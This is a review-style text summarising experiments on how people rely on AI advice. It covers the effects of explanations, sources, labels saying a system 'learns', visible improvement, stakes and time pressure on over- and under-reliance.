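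Probabilities failed on the logic questions because GPT-5 often gave a very high probability to a wrong answer, so people could not use them to spot its mistakes. The researchers got these probabilities by asking the model how confident it was, while DCNet's came from its internal scores. The task, the AI system, the explanations and the quality of the probabilities all changed between the two experiments, so the results don't show which change mattered most. Explanations have also reduced overreliance on AI in hard mazes, which suggests that ease of checking was important.

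### Sources and contradictions

A link to a source lets people check an answer more directly than an explanation does. Kim and colleagues compared the two in August 2024 with 308 American adults. Each answered eight factual yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, after reading a reply from a fictional language model called Theta. Theta was wrong half the time. Its replies gave an answer either alone or with an explanation, three links, or both.

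The first two columns below are rates from the experiment. The third is the overall accuracy they produce, and the last is what that accuracy would be if people reacted the same way to a model that was right 90 per cent of the time.

| Reply | Agreed with right answer | Agreed with wrong answer | Accuracy, model right 50% | Accuracy, model right 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
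| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

When an answer came without an explanation or sources, people agreed with it more often if it was wrong, because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong by themselves. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones, as expected if sources make answers easier to check.

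Sources alone protected best against wrong answers, but they don't always give the best overall result. At these rates, explanations alone lead to more correct decisions than sources alone when the model is right more than about 75 per cent of the time, and giving both does so when it is right more than about 57 per cent of the time. A model that is wrong half the time is far worse than the systems people use now, so an experiment well designed for studying errors can favour a format that would leave users with fewer correct answers in practice.

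Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source, and people clicked in only about a quarter of the cases where they could. When Theta was wrong, those who clicked answered correctly 37.0 per cent of the time, against 24.2 per cent for those who didn't. Part of that difference may arise because careful people are more likely both to open links and to answer correctly. The links were also real, relevant and mostly accurate, and Kim and colleagues note that this is not always true of chatbots' sources.

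Some of Theta's wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which would make the share about half. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7 per cent of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3 per cent of the time when it did not. The contradictions arose by chance in the explanations for three of the twelve questions, so differences between the questions may account for some of the gap.

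People are much more willing to look at evidence when it is easy to reach. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) put two documents behind boxes on the same screen as the AI's verdict. Their 208 participants judged eight claims taken from professional fact-checking websites, with verdicts from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a medium-sized open language model. For each claim, participants could use the AI's prediction or do more research. The groups differed in the explanation they saw.

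| Explanation | Used right predictions | Used wrong predictions | Participants who opened every document |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, only the verdict and a certainty score | 72.8% | 35.5% | 83% |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 57% |
| Reasons for the AI's uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 55% |

The type of explanation did not reliably change how often people used the AI's predictions, whether those predictions were right or wrong. Warren and colleagues had hoped that reasons for uncertainty would show where the AI was weak, but some participants found them contradictory and confusing. People who had explanations did open fewer documents, perhaps because the explanations gave them enough to decide.

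The experiment does not show whether evidence on the screen prevents overreliance, because every group could open the documents. Participants used only about one in three wrong predictions, but this rate is not comparable with the agreement rates in Kim and colleagues' experiment. Anyone with doubts could choose "do more research" instead of committing to an answer, while Kim and colleagues' participants had to say yes or no.

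### Pooled results

A single experiment with 20 people in a group can show an effect in either direction by chance, so pooling many experiments gives a better estimate of the typical effect. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 studies from 27 articles on explainable AI (XAI), in which every decision was either correct or incorrect. The effects are in standard deviations, a measure of how much individual scores typically vary.

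| Comparison | Effect on accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI with explanations, against no AI | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| AI with explanations, against AI alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

Most of the benefit came from the AI's answers, and very little came from explaining them. In the used-car experiment, participants' accuracy had a standard deviation of 11.5 percentage points, so an effect of 0.09 standard deviations would mean about one more correct decision in a hundred. An earlier pooled analysis of nine articles found a similarly small effect, which was not statistically significant.

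Even the overall effect of 0.09 may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, which is the risk that flaws in its design or reporting, such as unclear random assignment or the exclusion of many participants, distorted the result. The added effect of explanations was 0.05 in studies with a low risk, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in those with a high risk. Without the high-risk studies, the overall effect falls to 0.07 and is no longer statistically significant. Using a standard test, Haag found no sign that journals had left unfavourable results unpublished.

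No single type of explanation stood out. Feature highlights added 0.11, examples 0.07 and counterfactuals −0.02, but the differences were not reliable. Haag suggests that a type of explanation may suit some tasks and not others, in which case an average over tasks would hide the benefit. The analysis covered only these three types, so it doesn't show whether sources help, or whether written reasons of the kind that did well on the logic questions usually help.

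Mishra and colleagues report that, across the 106 experiments Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) examined, people working with an AI did worse on average than whichever of the two did better alone. This is consistent with Haag's finding that AI help improves people's decisions, because people can improve a lot and still do worse than the AI. Participants in the used-car experiment were about 13 points below the AI without explanations and about 10 points below it with them.

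Atf and Lewis combined 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.2 between how explainable a system was and how much people trusted it. They call the link moderate in one place and weak in another. Weak is more accurate, because a correlation of that size accounts for only about 4 per cent of the variation in trust. Results also varied widely between studies.

A rough conversion puts the results for trust and performance on the same scale. If half the people in a study had explanations and half did not, a correlation of 0.2 would mean that the two groups' average trust differed by about 0.4 standard deviations, over four times the effect on accuracy that Haag found. This ratio should not be taken literally, because the two analyses cover different studies and a correlation can't prove that explanations caused the extra trust.

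### Why trust can rise without better decisions

Explanations can change people's behaviour a good deal and still have little effect on accuracy. Take a task with two options in which the AI is right in a share r of cases. Suppose an explanation makes people follow right advice and wrong advice more often by the same amount, d. They gain d in the cases where the AI is right and lose d in the others, so

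change in accuracy = d × (2r − 1)

If people follow the AI ten percentage points more often, their accuracy rises by five points when the AI is right 75 per cent of the time and by one point when it is right 55 per cent of the time. Their accuracy doesn't change when the AI is right half the time, and it falls when the AI is right less often than that. In the used-car experiment, showing the separate verdicts made people follow the AI about 5.2 points more often. The formula predicts that this would raise accuracy by 2.6 points, and the actual gain was 2.2 points.

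Explanations can help people judge when to trust an answer only if readers react differently to good and bad reasons, and they often don't. Kim and colleagues asked participants to rate how well each reply justified its answer, on a seven-point scale. Replies with an explanation but no sources averaged 5.52 when the answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong. Replies with neither scored below 3. Explanations also made people more confident in their final answers, whether the system was right or wrong. Mishra and colleagues cite an experiment in which placebo explanations, which contained no useful information, could increase trust.

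In a smaller experiment, Cohen and colleagues separated the effect of an AI's answer from the effect of its explanation by showing them one after the other to the same 27 people. For each visual puzzle, participants answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw a written explanation or a heatmap. They could change their own answer after seeing the AI's answer and again after seeing the explanation.

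| Stage | Correct answers | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Before any help | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

Seeing the AI's answer made people more accurate, but their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation, which did not improve their accuracy. The experiment had so few participants that it could have missed a modest gain in accuracy from explanations, and people who have already answered twice may be reluctant to change their minds again. When people disagreed with the AI, how often they switched to its answer varied with their confidence, from 81.8 per cent of the time if it had been lowest to 35.9 per cent if it had been highest.

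Trust can also reduce the checking that would reveal mistakes. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, which also produced the 0.425 correlation between trust and following advice, people who trusted the AI more reported using its explanations more (correlation 0.26) and the evidence less (−0.29). The paper also lists negative correlations between trust and following the AI within all three groups, which are hard to reconcile with the positive overall correlation. These are probably mislabelled, because their average almost exactly matches the correlation between trust and using the evidence.

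People who trust the AI may see less reason to open the documents, but opening them may also reveal mistakes that lower trust. One participant said distrust led them to check: "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

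## Experiments comparing fixed rules with learning systems

There are sensible reasons to trust either an algorithm that follows fixed rules or one that keeps learning. People who check an algorithm's answers gradually find out where it goes wrong, and what they learn stays useful if the rules are fixed but can go out of date if the algorithm keeps learning. But a learning system may stop making a mistake that a fixed rule would repeat until someone rewrote it.

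### Four differences in one loan decision

The phrase "rule-based or learning" mixes together who wrote the rules, whether people can follow them, how accurate the system is, and whether it changes during use. Suppose a loan applicant earns $40,000 a year and has missed two payments. The bank could assess her in any of these ways:

- A written rule gives two points for every $10,000 of income, subtracts three for every missed payment, and approves anyone with at least four points. She scores 8 − 6 = 2, so the bank refuses her.
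- A model trained once, on 50,000 past loans, puts her chance of defaulting at 9 per cent. The bank lends to anyone below 10 per cent, so she gets the loan.
- A model that keeps updating also gives 9 per cent in March. By September, more borrowers in her line of work have defaulted, and it gives 12 per cent. The bank would now refuse her, although nothing about her has changed.

Both models count as learning systems, but the one trained only once does not learn from the loans it helps to make. A chatbot often combines the two, since it stays fixed until its maker replaces the model and then changes suddenly.

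The four differences need not occur together. A computer can use data to derive a three-line scorecard that any loan officer could read, while people may write a rulebook of 4,000 clauses that is too long for anyone to follow, and either could be the more accurate.

### The belief that algorithms cannot learn

Participants in Dietvorst's early experiments thought people were better than a model at learning from mistakes. In *How to overcome algorithm aversion*, Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) tested whether this belief lowers trust. They ran seven preregistered studies with a total of 2,500 online workers, who read descriptions of algorithms but did not use one.

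In the first study, 200 people used a seven-point scale to rate how much humans and algorithms can learn while doing a task. Humans scored 5.78 and algorithms 4.60 for recommending medical treatments, and the gap was similar for predicting personality. In the second, another 200 people read that either a psychologist or an algorithm had judged personality correctly 80 per cent of the time. They trusted the psychologist slightly more (4.99 against 4.62) and thought the psychologist much better able to learn from mistakes (5.77 against 4.48). Statistically, this belief accounted for part of the gap in trust. But participants rated their trust first, so a general dislike of the algorithm could have lowered both ratings.

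In the other five studies, some participants saw evidence that the algorithm learns. This was usually an improving record, such as 60, then 70, then 80 per cent correct, while other participants saw only the final figure.

| Task and participants | Sign of learning | Measure | Without the sign | With the sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging personality (400) | Improving record | Trust, 1 to 7 | 4.48 | 5.00 |
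| Judging personality (300) | Improving record | Chose the algorithm over a psychologist | 50.5% | 66.3% |
| Recommending romantic partners (400) | Improving record | Trust, 1 to 7 | 4.47 | 4.99 |
| Recommending romantic partners (same 400) | Statement that it learns from each mistake | Trust, 1 to 7 | 4.47 | 5.05 |
| Rating an artwork (200) | The words "machine learning" | Chose the algorithm over themselves | 43.6% | 66.7% |
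| Choosing an artwork (800) | Improving record | Preference for the algorithm over a curator, 0 to 100 | 41.0 | 47.7 |

Every sign of learning raised people's trust in the algorithm. An improving record made almost no difference to their trust in the psychologist (4.97 with it and 4.96 without it), perhaps because they already assumed that a psychologist learns.

The improving records may also have made the algorithm look more accurate. In the personality studies, the figures covered the "first 3 months", the "first 6 months" and the "first year". If these periods are taken literally and each month had the same number of cases, an algorithm that was right 70 per cent of the time over six months and 80 per cent over the year was right 90 per cent of the time in the second half of the year. A reader who worked this out had a good reason to prefer the improving algorithm to one that stayed at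 80 per cent. That can't be the whole explanation, though, because the same figures didn't raise trust in the psychologist.

The final study avoids this problem. In one version, the share of the algorithm's picks that sold rose from 55 to 60 to 65 per cent over successive years. In the other, it was 65 per cent over two years. People liked the improving algorithm more, even though it was no better now and had done worse before. Signs of learning therefore seem to help even when an algorithm is still far from perfect, which bears on Dietvorst's conjecture that learning systems appeal to people because they might become nearly perfect.

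Giving participants an accuracy figure for the algorithm affected their choices at least as much as showing them that it was improving. When participants knew nothing about the algorithm's record, 26.7 per cent chose it over the psychologist. Telling them that it was right 80 per cent of the time raised this share by 24 percentage points, and showing them an improving record added another 16. Participants had no figures for the psychologist, so some may have preferred the algorithm because they knew something about it.

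### Being told that a system learns

The artwork-rating study best isolates the effect of a label, because the two groups' instructions differed only in the words "machine learning". Those words raised the share of participants who chose the algorithm by 23 percentage points. But Reich and colleagues did not ask these participants whether they thought the algorithm could learn, and "machine learning" may also suggest that a system is modern or powerful. Participants also had little money at stake, because the prize was a lottery for ten cents.

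*Preventing algorithm aversion* (2025) reports five studies with 1,167 participants, who had incentives to do well in financial or healthcare tasks. The studies measured whether people preferred an algorithm and whether they took its advice. People used algorithms labelled "learning" more than unlabelled ones. Once the advice passed a certain level of accuracy, further improvements increased the use of labelled algorithms more than unlabelled ones. This matters because a label that increased use equally at every level of accuracy would promote bad algorithms as much as good ones.

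Reich and colleagues go too far in suggesting that companies can justifiably describe almost any current algorithm as machine learning because almost all of them keep updating. A bank's model that is trained once and never updated is a product of machine learning, but it will make the same mistake next year. A customer who takes the label to mean that the model learns from its mistakes will trust it for a false reason.

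Differences in terminology may also make experiments harder to compare. Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021), in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, ask whether terminology affects how people perceive and evaluate decision-making systems, and treat this as a matter of research method and replicability. If it does, two experiments could produce different results because researchers called the adviser an "algorithm" in one and "software" in the other.

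### Seeing a system improve

In *Watch Me Improve*, Berger, Adam and colleagues (2020) let people watch an adviser get better. The participants, 452 American online workers, forecast the number of calls a call centre would receive in a day from six clues, such as the day of the week and recent sales. They completed eight practice rounds, then a ninth in judge-advisor form that determined their bonus.

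The adviser was either an "Industry Expert" or "Prediction Software", and both gave the same forecasts. Some participants first encountered the adviser in the ninth round, while others saw its forecasts and the true numbers throughout practice. Those who saw it in practice were shown one of two versions. The adviser's error stayed around 5.5 per cent in one version and fell from 12.0 to 4.5 per cent in the other. In the eighth round, the error was 4.5 per cent in both. The table gives the average weight of advice in the ninth round.

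| Adviser during practice | Human expert | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Not seen | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Seen, not improving | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Seen, improving | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Seeing the software make errors without improving nearly halved the weight people gave its advice, and seeing it improve restored about two thirds of the loss. Both differences were statistically significant. The difference between the human expert and the software that did not improve was only marginally significant. Among people who had not seen the adviser perform, the software's advantage over the expert could be due to chance.

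People gave more weight to the improving software even though its average error over all eight rounds was higher (6.3 per cent against 5.5). This was probably sensible, because recent results are a better guide to a changing system, and the software's average error over the last four rounds was about 4.8 per cent.

A rough calculation suggests how much weight each adviser deserved. People in an earlier test of the task had an average error of 5.5 per cent. If their errors were unrelated to the adviser's, the best weights are inversely proportional to the squared errors. An adviser with an error of 5.5 per cent then deserves a weight of 0.50, and one that has reached 4.5 per cent deserves

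5.5² / (5.5² + 4.5²) = 0.60

By this standard, people relied too little on the software that did not improve (0.40) and too much on the equally accurate expert (0.64). They relied on both improving advisers about the right amount. They were furthest from the standard with software they had never seen at work, which they relied on too much (0.75), so part of the drop in reliance after they saw its errors was justified.

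Berger and colleagues excluded 184 of the 636 people who completed the experiment, for reasons such as failing an attention check or answering unusually fast or slowly. They also scripted the forecasts instead of using software that learned. The error in these forecasts fell smoothly, but the researchers note that real learning systems can get temporarily worse. How people react when an update introduces new mistakes is therefore still an open question.

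An honest record of improvement shows that a system got better, at least for a while, so it is better evidence of learning than the label "learning", which anyone can attach to a system that never improves. In the dating study by Reich and colleagues, a statement that the algorithm learns raised trust about as much as a record of its improvement, so people did not seem to demand the better evidence.

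### When a simple rule disappoints

Haubitz, Lehmann and colleagues (2021), in *The Risk of Algorithm Transparency*, found that reading a simple method can discourage people from using it, even though fixed rules are supposed to earn trust because people can read them. About 95 per cent of the 450 students they asked about algorithms in management wanted both algorithmic advice and an explanation of how it worked.

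The same class then had to choose which spare parts to stock without exceeding a weight limit. The algorithm ranked the parts by value per unit of weight and selected them in that order until it reached the limit. This method does not always find the best selection, but it did on every problem the researchers used. Students who read an explanation of the method followed its advice less often than students who did not, so the explanation led them to reject more correct advice.

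The working paper's main experiment used forecasts of demand for ten products. All participants saw the same advice, but some were told nothing about the method behind it, some read about a simple method and some read about a complex one. Compared with participants who got no explanation, those who read about the simple method used the advice less and those who read about the complex one used it more. People who thought the method too simple for the task used its advice much less, while thinking it too complex made no significant difference. *The risk of algorithm transparency* (Lehmann, Haubitz and colleagues, 2022), the published version, draws on a set of laboratory experiments, so the working paper's single main experiment should not be relied on too heavily.

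Haubitz and colleagues attribute the result to what people expect of algorithms. They cite a survey by Logg and colleagues in which 42 per cent of respondents described an algorithm as a set of mathematical equations, and only 14 per cent as a single formula or piece of logic. Someone who expects advanced mathematics may be disappointed by a ranked list.

Whether that reaction is a mistake depends on the task. The products' simulated demand varied around a stable average, so a sophisticated method had little advantage over a simple one. But ice cream sales rise every summer, so a manager would be right to distrust an ice cream forecast that ignored the season.

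### Experts who choose the inputs

People also help design learning systems, for instance by choosing which facts a model may use. Kornowicz and Thommes (2025), in *Algorithm, expert, or both?*, tested whether this affects reliance on the model. In August 2023, 216 people in Britain judged whether patients had cardiovascular disease and whether the home team had won a football match. They saw 12 facts about each case, and a model trained on past cases used six of them. When the model's answer differed from a participant's first answer, the participant saw it and could switch.

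About half the participants chose, for each task, whether experts, an algorithm or both would select the model's six facts. They picked both in 47.7 per cent of choices, experts alone in 32.1 per cent and an algorithm alone in 20.2 per cent. The researchers randomly assigned one of these methods to the other participants. The facts and the advice were the same under every method.

Whether an algorithm or experts selected the facts had no significant effect on how often people switched, and neither did being able to choose the method. The odds of switching were about 21 per cent lower with the algorithm, but the data are compatible with anything from 47 per cent lower to 17 per cent higher, so the method may still matter. Even so, a stated preference for expert involvement is weak evidence that people will follow an expert-designed system more.

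The subject of the decision mattered more. When people disagreed with the model, they switched to its answer in 53.9 per cent of cases about patients and 37.8 per cent of cases about football, although the model was right more often in the football disagreements (69.4 per cent against 53.0). They had no feedback or accuracy figures to show this. Across both tasks, they were right in 47.5 per cent of disagreements. They would have done about as well by switching equally often at random, and would have been right in 62.3 per cent by always following the model.

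### Reasons to trust each kind

A fixed system is predictable, so its users can learn over time where it makes errors. Suppose a loan officer finds that a system is right about 95 per cent of salaried applicants and 70 per cent of self-employed ones. She can then save her checks for the self-employed. If an update reverses those figures, she will keep checking the wrong people until she notices. This advantage comes from the system staying the same, so it applies equally to a model that is no longer updated, even if nobody can interpret it.

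A readable rule also lets people find some errors before they affect anyone. The officer can see that the points rule treats a payment missed ten years ago like one missed last month, and can object.

The case for a learning system is strongest when conditions change or when there is little data at the start. Berger and colleagues consider continued learning necessary in both situations. Suppose a written rule is right 85 per cent of the time in its first year and loses three points a year as the economy changes, while an updating model starts at 78 per cent and gains two points a year. The rule is still ahead in the second year, by 82 to 80, but behind in the third, by 79 to 82. Someone who chose between them in the first year would end up trusting the less accurate system. A learned model can also use combinations of facts that nobody would think to write into a rule, though this helps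 only if those combinations are predictive.

Learning also requires useful feedback. If a bank's model wrongly refuses most self-employed applicants, the bank collects little evidence that could correct the mistake, however often the model updates.

None of these experiments holds accuracy and transparency equal while varying how the system really works. Reich and colleagues varied descriptions, Berger and colleagues scripted their forecasts, and Kornowicz and Thommes described the same model in different ways. Haubitz and colleagues kept the advice identical, but compared a method that is easy to follow with one that is not.

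A better experiment could give each loan officer one of two equally readable scorecards, each with five factors. Credit experts would write one, and a computer would derive the other from past loans. The researchers would use only cases on which both scorecards agreed, so that every officer saw the same advice, much as Yin and colleagues did with their four speed-dating models. Half of each group would use a scorecard that stayed fixed, and half would use one that actually updated every week. Officers would see the updates, but accuracy would stay constant, so the researchers could tell whether officers were reacting to change itself rather than to improvement.

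With four groups, detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between any two would take about 175 officers per group, or 700 in all. In a second stage, the researchers would change lending conditions so that the fixed scorecards became less accurate while the updating ones adapted. They would record how often officers accepted right and wrong advice before and after the change, to see whether officers adjusted their reliance to the change in accuracy or stayed with the kind of system they had preferred at the start.

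## Experiments on hard decisions, time limits and costs

Most participants in the experiments so far judged a few dozen cases with no deadline. A loan officer has to finish a queue of files by the end of the day, and some are much harder than others. By the checking benchmark, she should accept more answers without checking them when checks are slow or scarce, and fewer when a mistake would cost more. Experimenters have tested parts of this by making tasks harder, raising payments, setting countdowns and charging for help.

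### Harder questions

Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021), in *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, ran three judge-advisor experiments in which 1,500 people online estimated the size of crowds in photographs. They labelled the advice as coming from either "an algorithm trained on 5000 images" or "the average guess of 5000 other ...". In the first two experiments, the advice was always the true number.

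The main effect of difficulty was that people used advice more, whatever its label. In the first experiment, weight of advice was about 0.13 higher on hard pictures than on easy ones when the advice was labelled as coming from a crowd, and about 0.17 higher when it was labelled as coming from an algorithm. People gave the algorithm's advice more weight than the crowd's by about 0.11 on easy pictures and 0.14 on hard ones. This increase is small (confidence interval 0.004 to 0.068), but it was nearly the same in all three experiments. In the second experiment, where each person saw both labels, the algorithm label made no clear difference on easy pictures, so the preference for algorithmic advice came from the hard ones.

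Relying on the advice made sense when it was always right, but in the third experiment half of it was twice the true number. People gave this bad advice about 0.11 less weight than good advice when they thought it came from the crowd, and about 0.14 less when they thought it came from an algorithm. They reacted slightly more strongly to the algorithm's errors, but far less strongly than the people who abandoned Dietvorst's model.

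Bogert and colleagues note that earlier experiments found that difficulty either reduced people's preference for algorithms or made no difference to it. Part of the disagreement may come from different meanings of "difficult". The people in a crowded photograph are hard to count, but there is a definite number that anyone with enough patience could find. Next year's sales are hard to forecast because they depend on things that haven't happened yet. Dietvorst and Bharti predict that people follow algorithms less on problems that are difficult in this second way, so the photographs don't test their prediction.

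In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) used mazes to vary how hard a task was and how easy its answer was to check. Across five studies, 731 participants had to find the real exit among four. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time, about as often as people working alone in pilot tests.

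Some participants also saw the AI's route as a coloured line on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the line went through a wall. Others got the same route in words ("left, up, right, up"), which they had to follow square by square. The table gives the effect on overreliance.

| Change | Size of maze | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|
| Larger maze, suggestion only | 10 × 10 to 25 × 25 | Rose |
| Adding a drawn route | 10 × 10 | No clear change |
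| Adding a drawn route | 25 × 25 | No clear change |
| Adding a drawn route | 50 × 50 | Fell |
| Drawing the route instead of writing it | 25 × 25 and 50 × 50 | Fell |
| Adding a written route | All three | No clear change |
| Paying 50 cents instead of 1 cent per correct answer | 50 × 50 | Fell |

This is close to what the benchmark implies. People can solve a small maze almost at a glance, so a drawn route saves them very little effort. In the largest maze it saves them a lot, as in Fok and Weld's example. The written route with the same information didn't help, because following it took about as much effort as solving the maze. Results for the middle size were too uncertain to rule out a modest benefit.

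Vasconcelos and colleagues also tested a version in which the mistakes were almost impossible to miss. In the largest maze, the line turned blue from the point where it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion. They were evidently willing to reject the AI's suggestion once they could see that it was wrong. But a system that can detect its own route crossing a wall could avoid recommending that exit, so a real one would rarely give such a warning. Even the ordinary drawn routes were unusually good explanations, because anyone who looked could see every mistake.

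### Payments and stakes

The payment result comes from 114 people who solved the largest mazes. They earned 1 cent for each correct answer in one half of the study and 50 cents in the other, and they accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the pay was higher.

A rough calculation suggests why. If an AI is right 80 per cent of the time and a check catches every mistake, checking adds 0.2 × 1 cent, or 0.2 cents, to expected earnings at the lower rate and 10 cents at the higher one. These studies usually paid $4 for 20 minutes, or a cent every three seconds, so a check was worth less than a second of a participant's time at the lower rate and 30 seconds at the higher one. Accepting wrong answers for a one-cent bonus may have been a sensible use of time, and experiments that pay very little per answer may overstate how much people over-rely on AI when they have something to lose.

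Financial incentives help only if people can find the right answer by trying harder. Yin and colleagues found no detectable effect of a ten-cent bonus in their speed-dating experiment, where participants had no way to verify a prediction. In an experiment on medical-style diagnosis, participants even overrelied more when the stakes were higher.

For that experiment, Johnson (2026), in *Raising the Stakes*, invented a bone disease of block-shaped creatures. The 52 online participants diagnosed 40 creatures from images, first alone and then with an AI that was right about 28 of them. One group read that the disease was mild and that they would get a £1.50 bonus, which would shrink if their accuracy fell below 75 per cent. The other group read that the disease was life-threatening, and had to reach 90 per cent to keep the whole of a £4.50 bonus. (Everyone got £4.50 in the end.)

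With the AI's help, the high-stakes group took longer over each diagnosis, was no more accurate, and accepted more of the wrong advice. When their own answer had been right and the AI's was wrong, people in the high-stakes group kept their answer in a median of 33% of cases, compared with 42% in the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.054).

In Johnson's low-stakes group, taking one standard deviation longer to decide was associated with three times the odds of keeping a correct answer despite wrong advice (an odds ratio of 3.09). In the high-stakes group, the odds ratio was 3.09 × 0.32, or about 0.99, so taking longer was associated with neither more deference nor less. Johnson concludes that people under high stakes deferred more to wrong advice the longer they thought, but his estimates suggest only that the extra time didn't help them.

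The story about a deadly disease may not have raised the stakes, since both groups gave the diagnoses a median importance of 5 out of 5. The stricter accuracy target may have mattered more, by making people doubt that their own judgement was good enough. Johnson suggests that they deferred because they found it hard to validate their own diagnoses. More money may have reduced overreliance in the maze task because people who work harder on a maze eventually find the exit.

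High stakes can also put people off an algorithm. In *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity* (2023), Filiz, Judek and colleagues asked participants to imagine running a business and to choose either an algorithm with a 70 per cent chance of success or a human expert with a 60 per cent chance to carry out its service. Each participant saw one of six services: driving, reading MRI scans, assessing criminal case files, matchmaking, choosing recipes or forecasting the weather. Participants earned €4 if the service succeeded, so choosing the algorithm was worth €2.80 on average and choosing the expert €2.40.

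People chose the expert more often when the possible consequences were more serious. Filiz and colleagues call this a tragedy because people gave up the better chance of success where success mattered most. Participants knew the odds and had to pass a test on the rules, so ignorance can't explain their choices.

But the stakes were imaginary and fell on other people, while the participant's own pay was the same in every scenario. For €0.40, a participant could express the view that a human should be accountable for a criminal case. That view may be mistaken, but holding it doesn't mean the person misjudged the odds. The services also differ in more than seriousness, and choosing once for a whole business differs from weighing advice case by case.

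The two experiments on stakes are compatible because they gave participants different alternatives. Johnson's participants could only compare the AI's judgement with their own unreliable judgement, while those in the business scenarios could hand the whole job to a trained professional.

### Less time

Time pressure could make people follow an algorithm more, because doing so saves them work, or less, because they have no time to take in its advice. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, looked at both possibilities with puzzles about sick aliens. Each alien had its own rules linking symptoms to medicines. The best medicine scored a full point, an acceptable second-best scored half a point, and the rest were wrong. The AI recommended the best medicine 60 per cent of the time, the second-best 20 per cent and a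 wrong one 20 per cent.

The main experiment had 316 American participants, who worked for 20 minutes. About half saw two timers, one for the whole session and one that counted down a recommended 60 seconds for each alien. They could take longer, but the second timer then turned red and ran into negative numbers. Some participants saw the AI's recommendation and a short explanation immediately, and others saw them only after giving a first answer. In the table, overreliance is the share of second-best and wrong recommendations that people followed.

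| | No timers | Timers |
|---|---|---|
| **No AI** | | |
| Average score | 66% | 51% |
| Seconds per alien | 86 | 44 |
| **AI's advice first** | | |
| Average score | 77% | 74% |
| Seconds per alien | 76 | 41 |
| Overreliance | 41% | 59% |
| **Own answer first** | | |
| Average score | 79% | 76% |
| Seconds per alien | 79 | 55 |
| Overreliance | 36% | 44% |

When the advice came first, the timers raised overreliance by 18 percentage points (p = 0.008) but lowered people's scores by only three points, compared with 15 points for people without an AI. The AI's help therefore raised scores by 11 points for people with plenty of time and by 23 points for people in a hurry.

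Asking people to answer before seeing the advice kept overreliance lower under time pressure, but slowed them down. At these rates, someone under time pressure would get through about 29 aliens in 20 minutes and earn about 22 points if the advice came first, compared with about 22 aliens and 17 points if they had to answer first. Showing the advice first is better for a warehouse sorting parcels, but a hospital might well prefer to have people answer first, because each extra mistake there does more harm than a short delay.

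An earlier experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, with 159 participants, did not find a clear rise in overreliance (p = 0.13). Its timers switched on and off every five minutes. People who had worked with a timer kept working quickly after it was removed, so the periods with and without timers became too similar to compare. If this also happens at work, a busy month could change how carefully people check an algorithm in the quiet month that follows.

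People also differed a good deal. Those who followed much of the bad advice in the first ten minutes tended to do so in the next ten. In an exploratory analysis of hard puzzles under time pressure, these people scored 55 per cent when the advice came first and 70 per cent when they had to answer first. The others did about equally well either way, so making everyone answer first would have helped only some of them.

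### Time before the advice and time after it

A deadline can shorten the time people have to think before they see the advice, the time they have to reconsider afterwards, or both. Cao and colleagues (2023) varied the two separately in tasks where people answered before seeing an AI's advice. According to a summary by Swaroop and colleagues, having less time before the first answer did not consistently make people rely more on the AI, but having less time after seeing its advice usually made them rely on it less.

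A single tendency may explain both this result and the apparently opposite one with the aliens. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, suggest that hurried people stay close to whichever answer came first. Time pressure would then increase reliance on the AI when its recommendation comes first, and reduce it when people form their own answer first. They also cite an experiment by Rastogi and colleagues in which people saw an AI's prediction at the start of each task, and those with more time moved further away from wrong predictions.

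The results from the alien puzzles only partly fit this. Overreliance rose a little, from 36 to 44 per cent, even among people who had answered first. But the timers there covered both periods, so they could have had two opposite effects.

An algorithm's speed matters for the same reason. Suppose a user has 60 seconds for each case. If the algorithm answers at once, she starts from its answer. If it takes 40 seconds, she has probably made up her mind by then and has only 20 seconds to change it. On this account, she would follow the slow algorithm less even when the advice is identical, whatever she thinks of its quality.

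*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested time pressure on people with professional training. The 28 participants, 25 of them pathologists, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later they repeated the task with help from a working AI model, whose predictions were accurate for about half the images and far off for many of the rest. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown.

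Rosbach and colleagues measured reliance with a version of weight of advice that always lies between 0 and 1:

distance from first estimate to final estimate ÷ (that distance + distance from final estimate to advice)

This equals the ordinary weight of advice whenever the final estimate lies between the first estimate and the advice. The average was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it (p = 0.017).

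The measure counts any change in an estimate, including movement away from the advice, and an estimate made two weeks later would differ somewhat even without an AI. But a regression that doesn't have this problem also showed more reliance on the AI with the countdown. The AI's prediction got a weight of 0.48 with the countdown and 0.41 without it.

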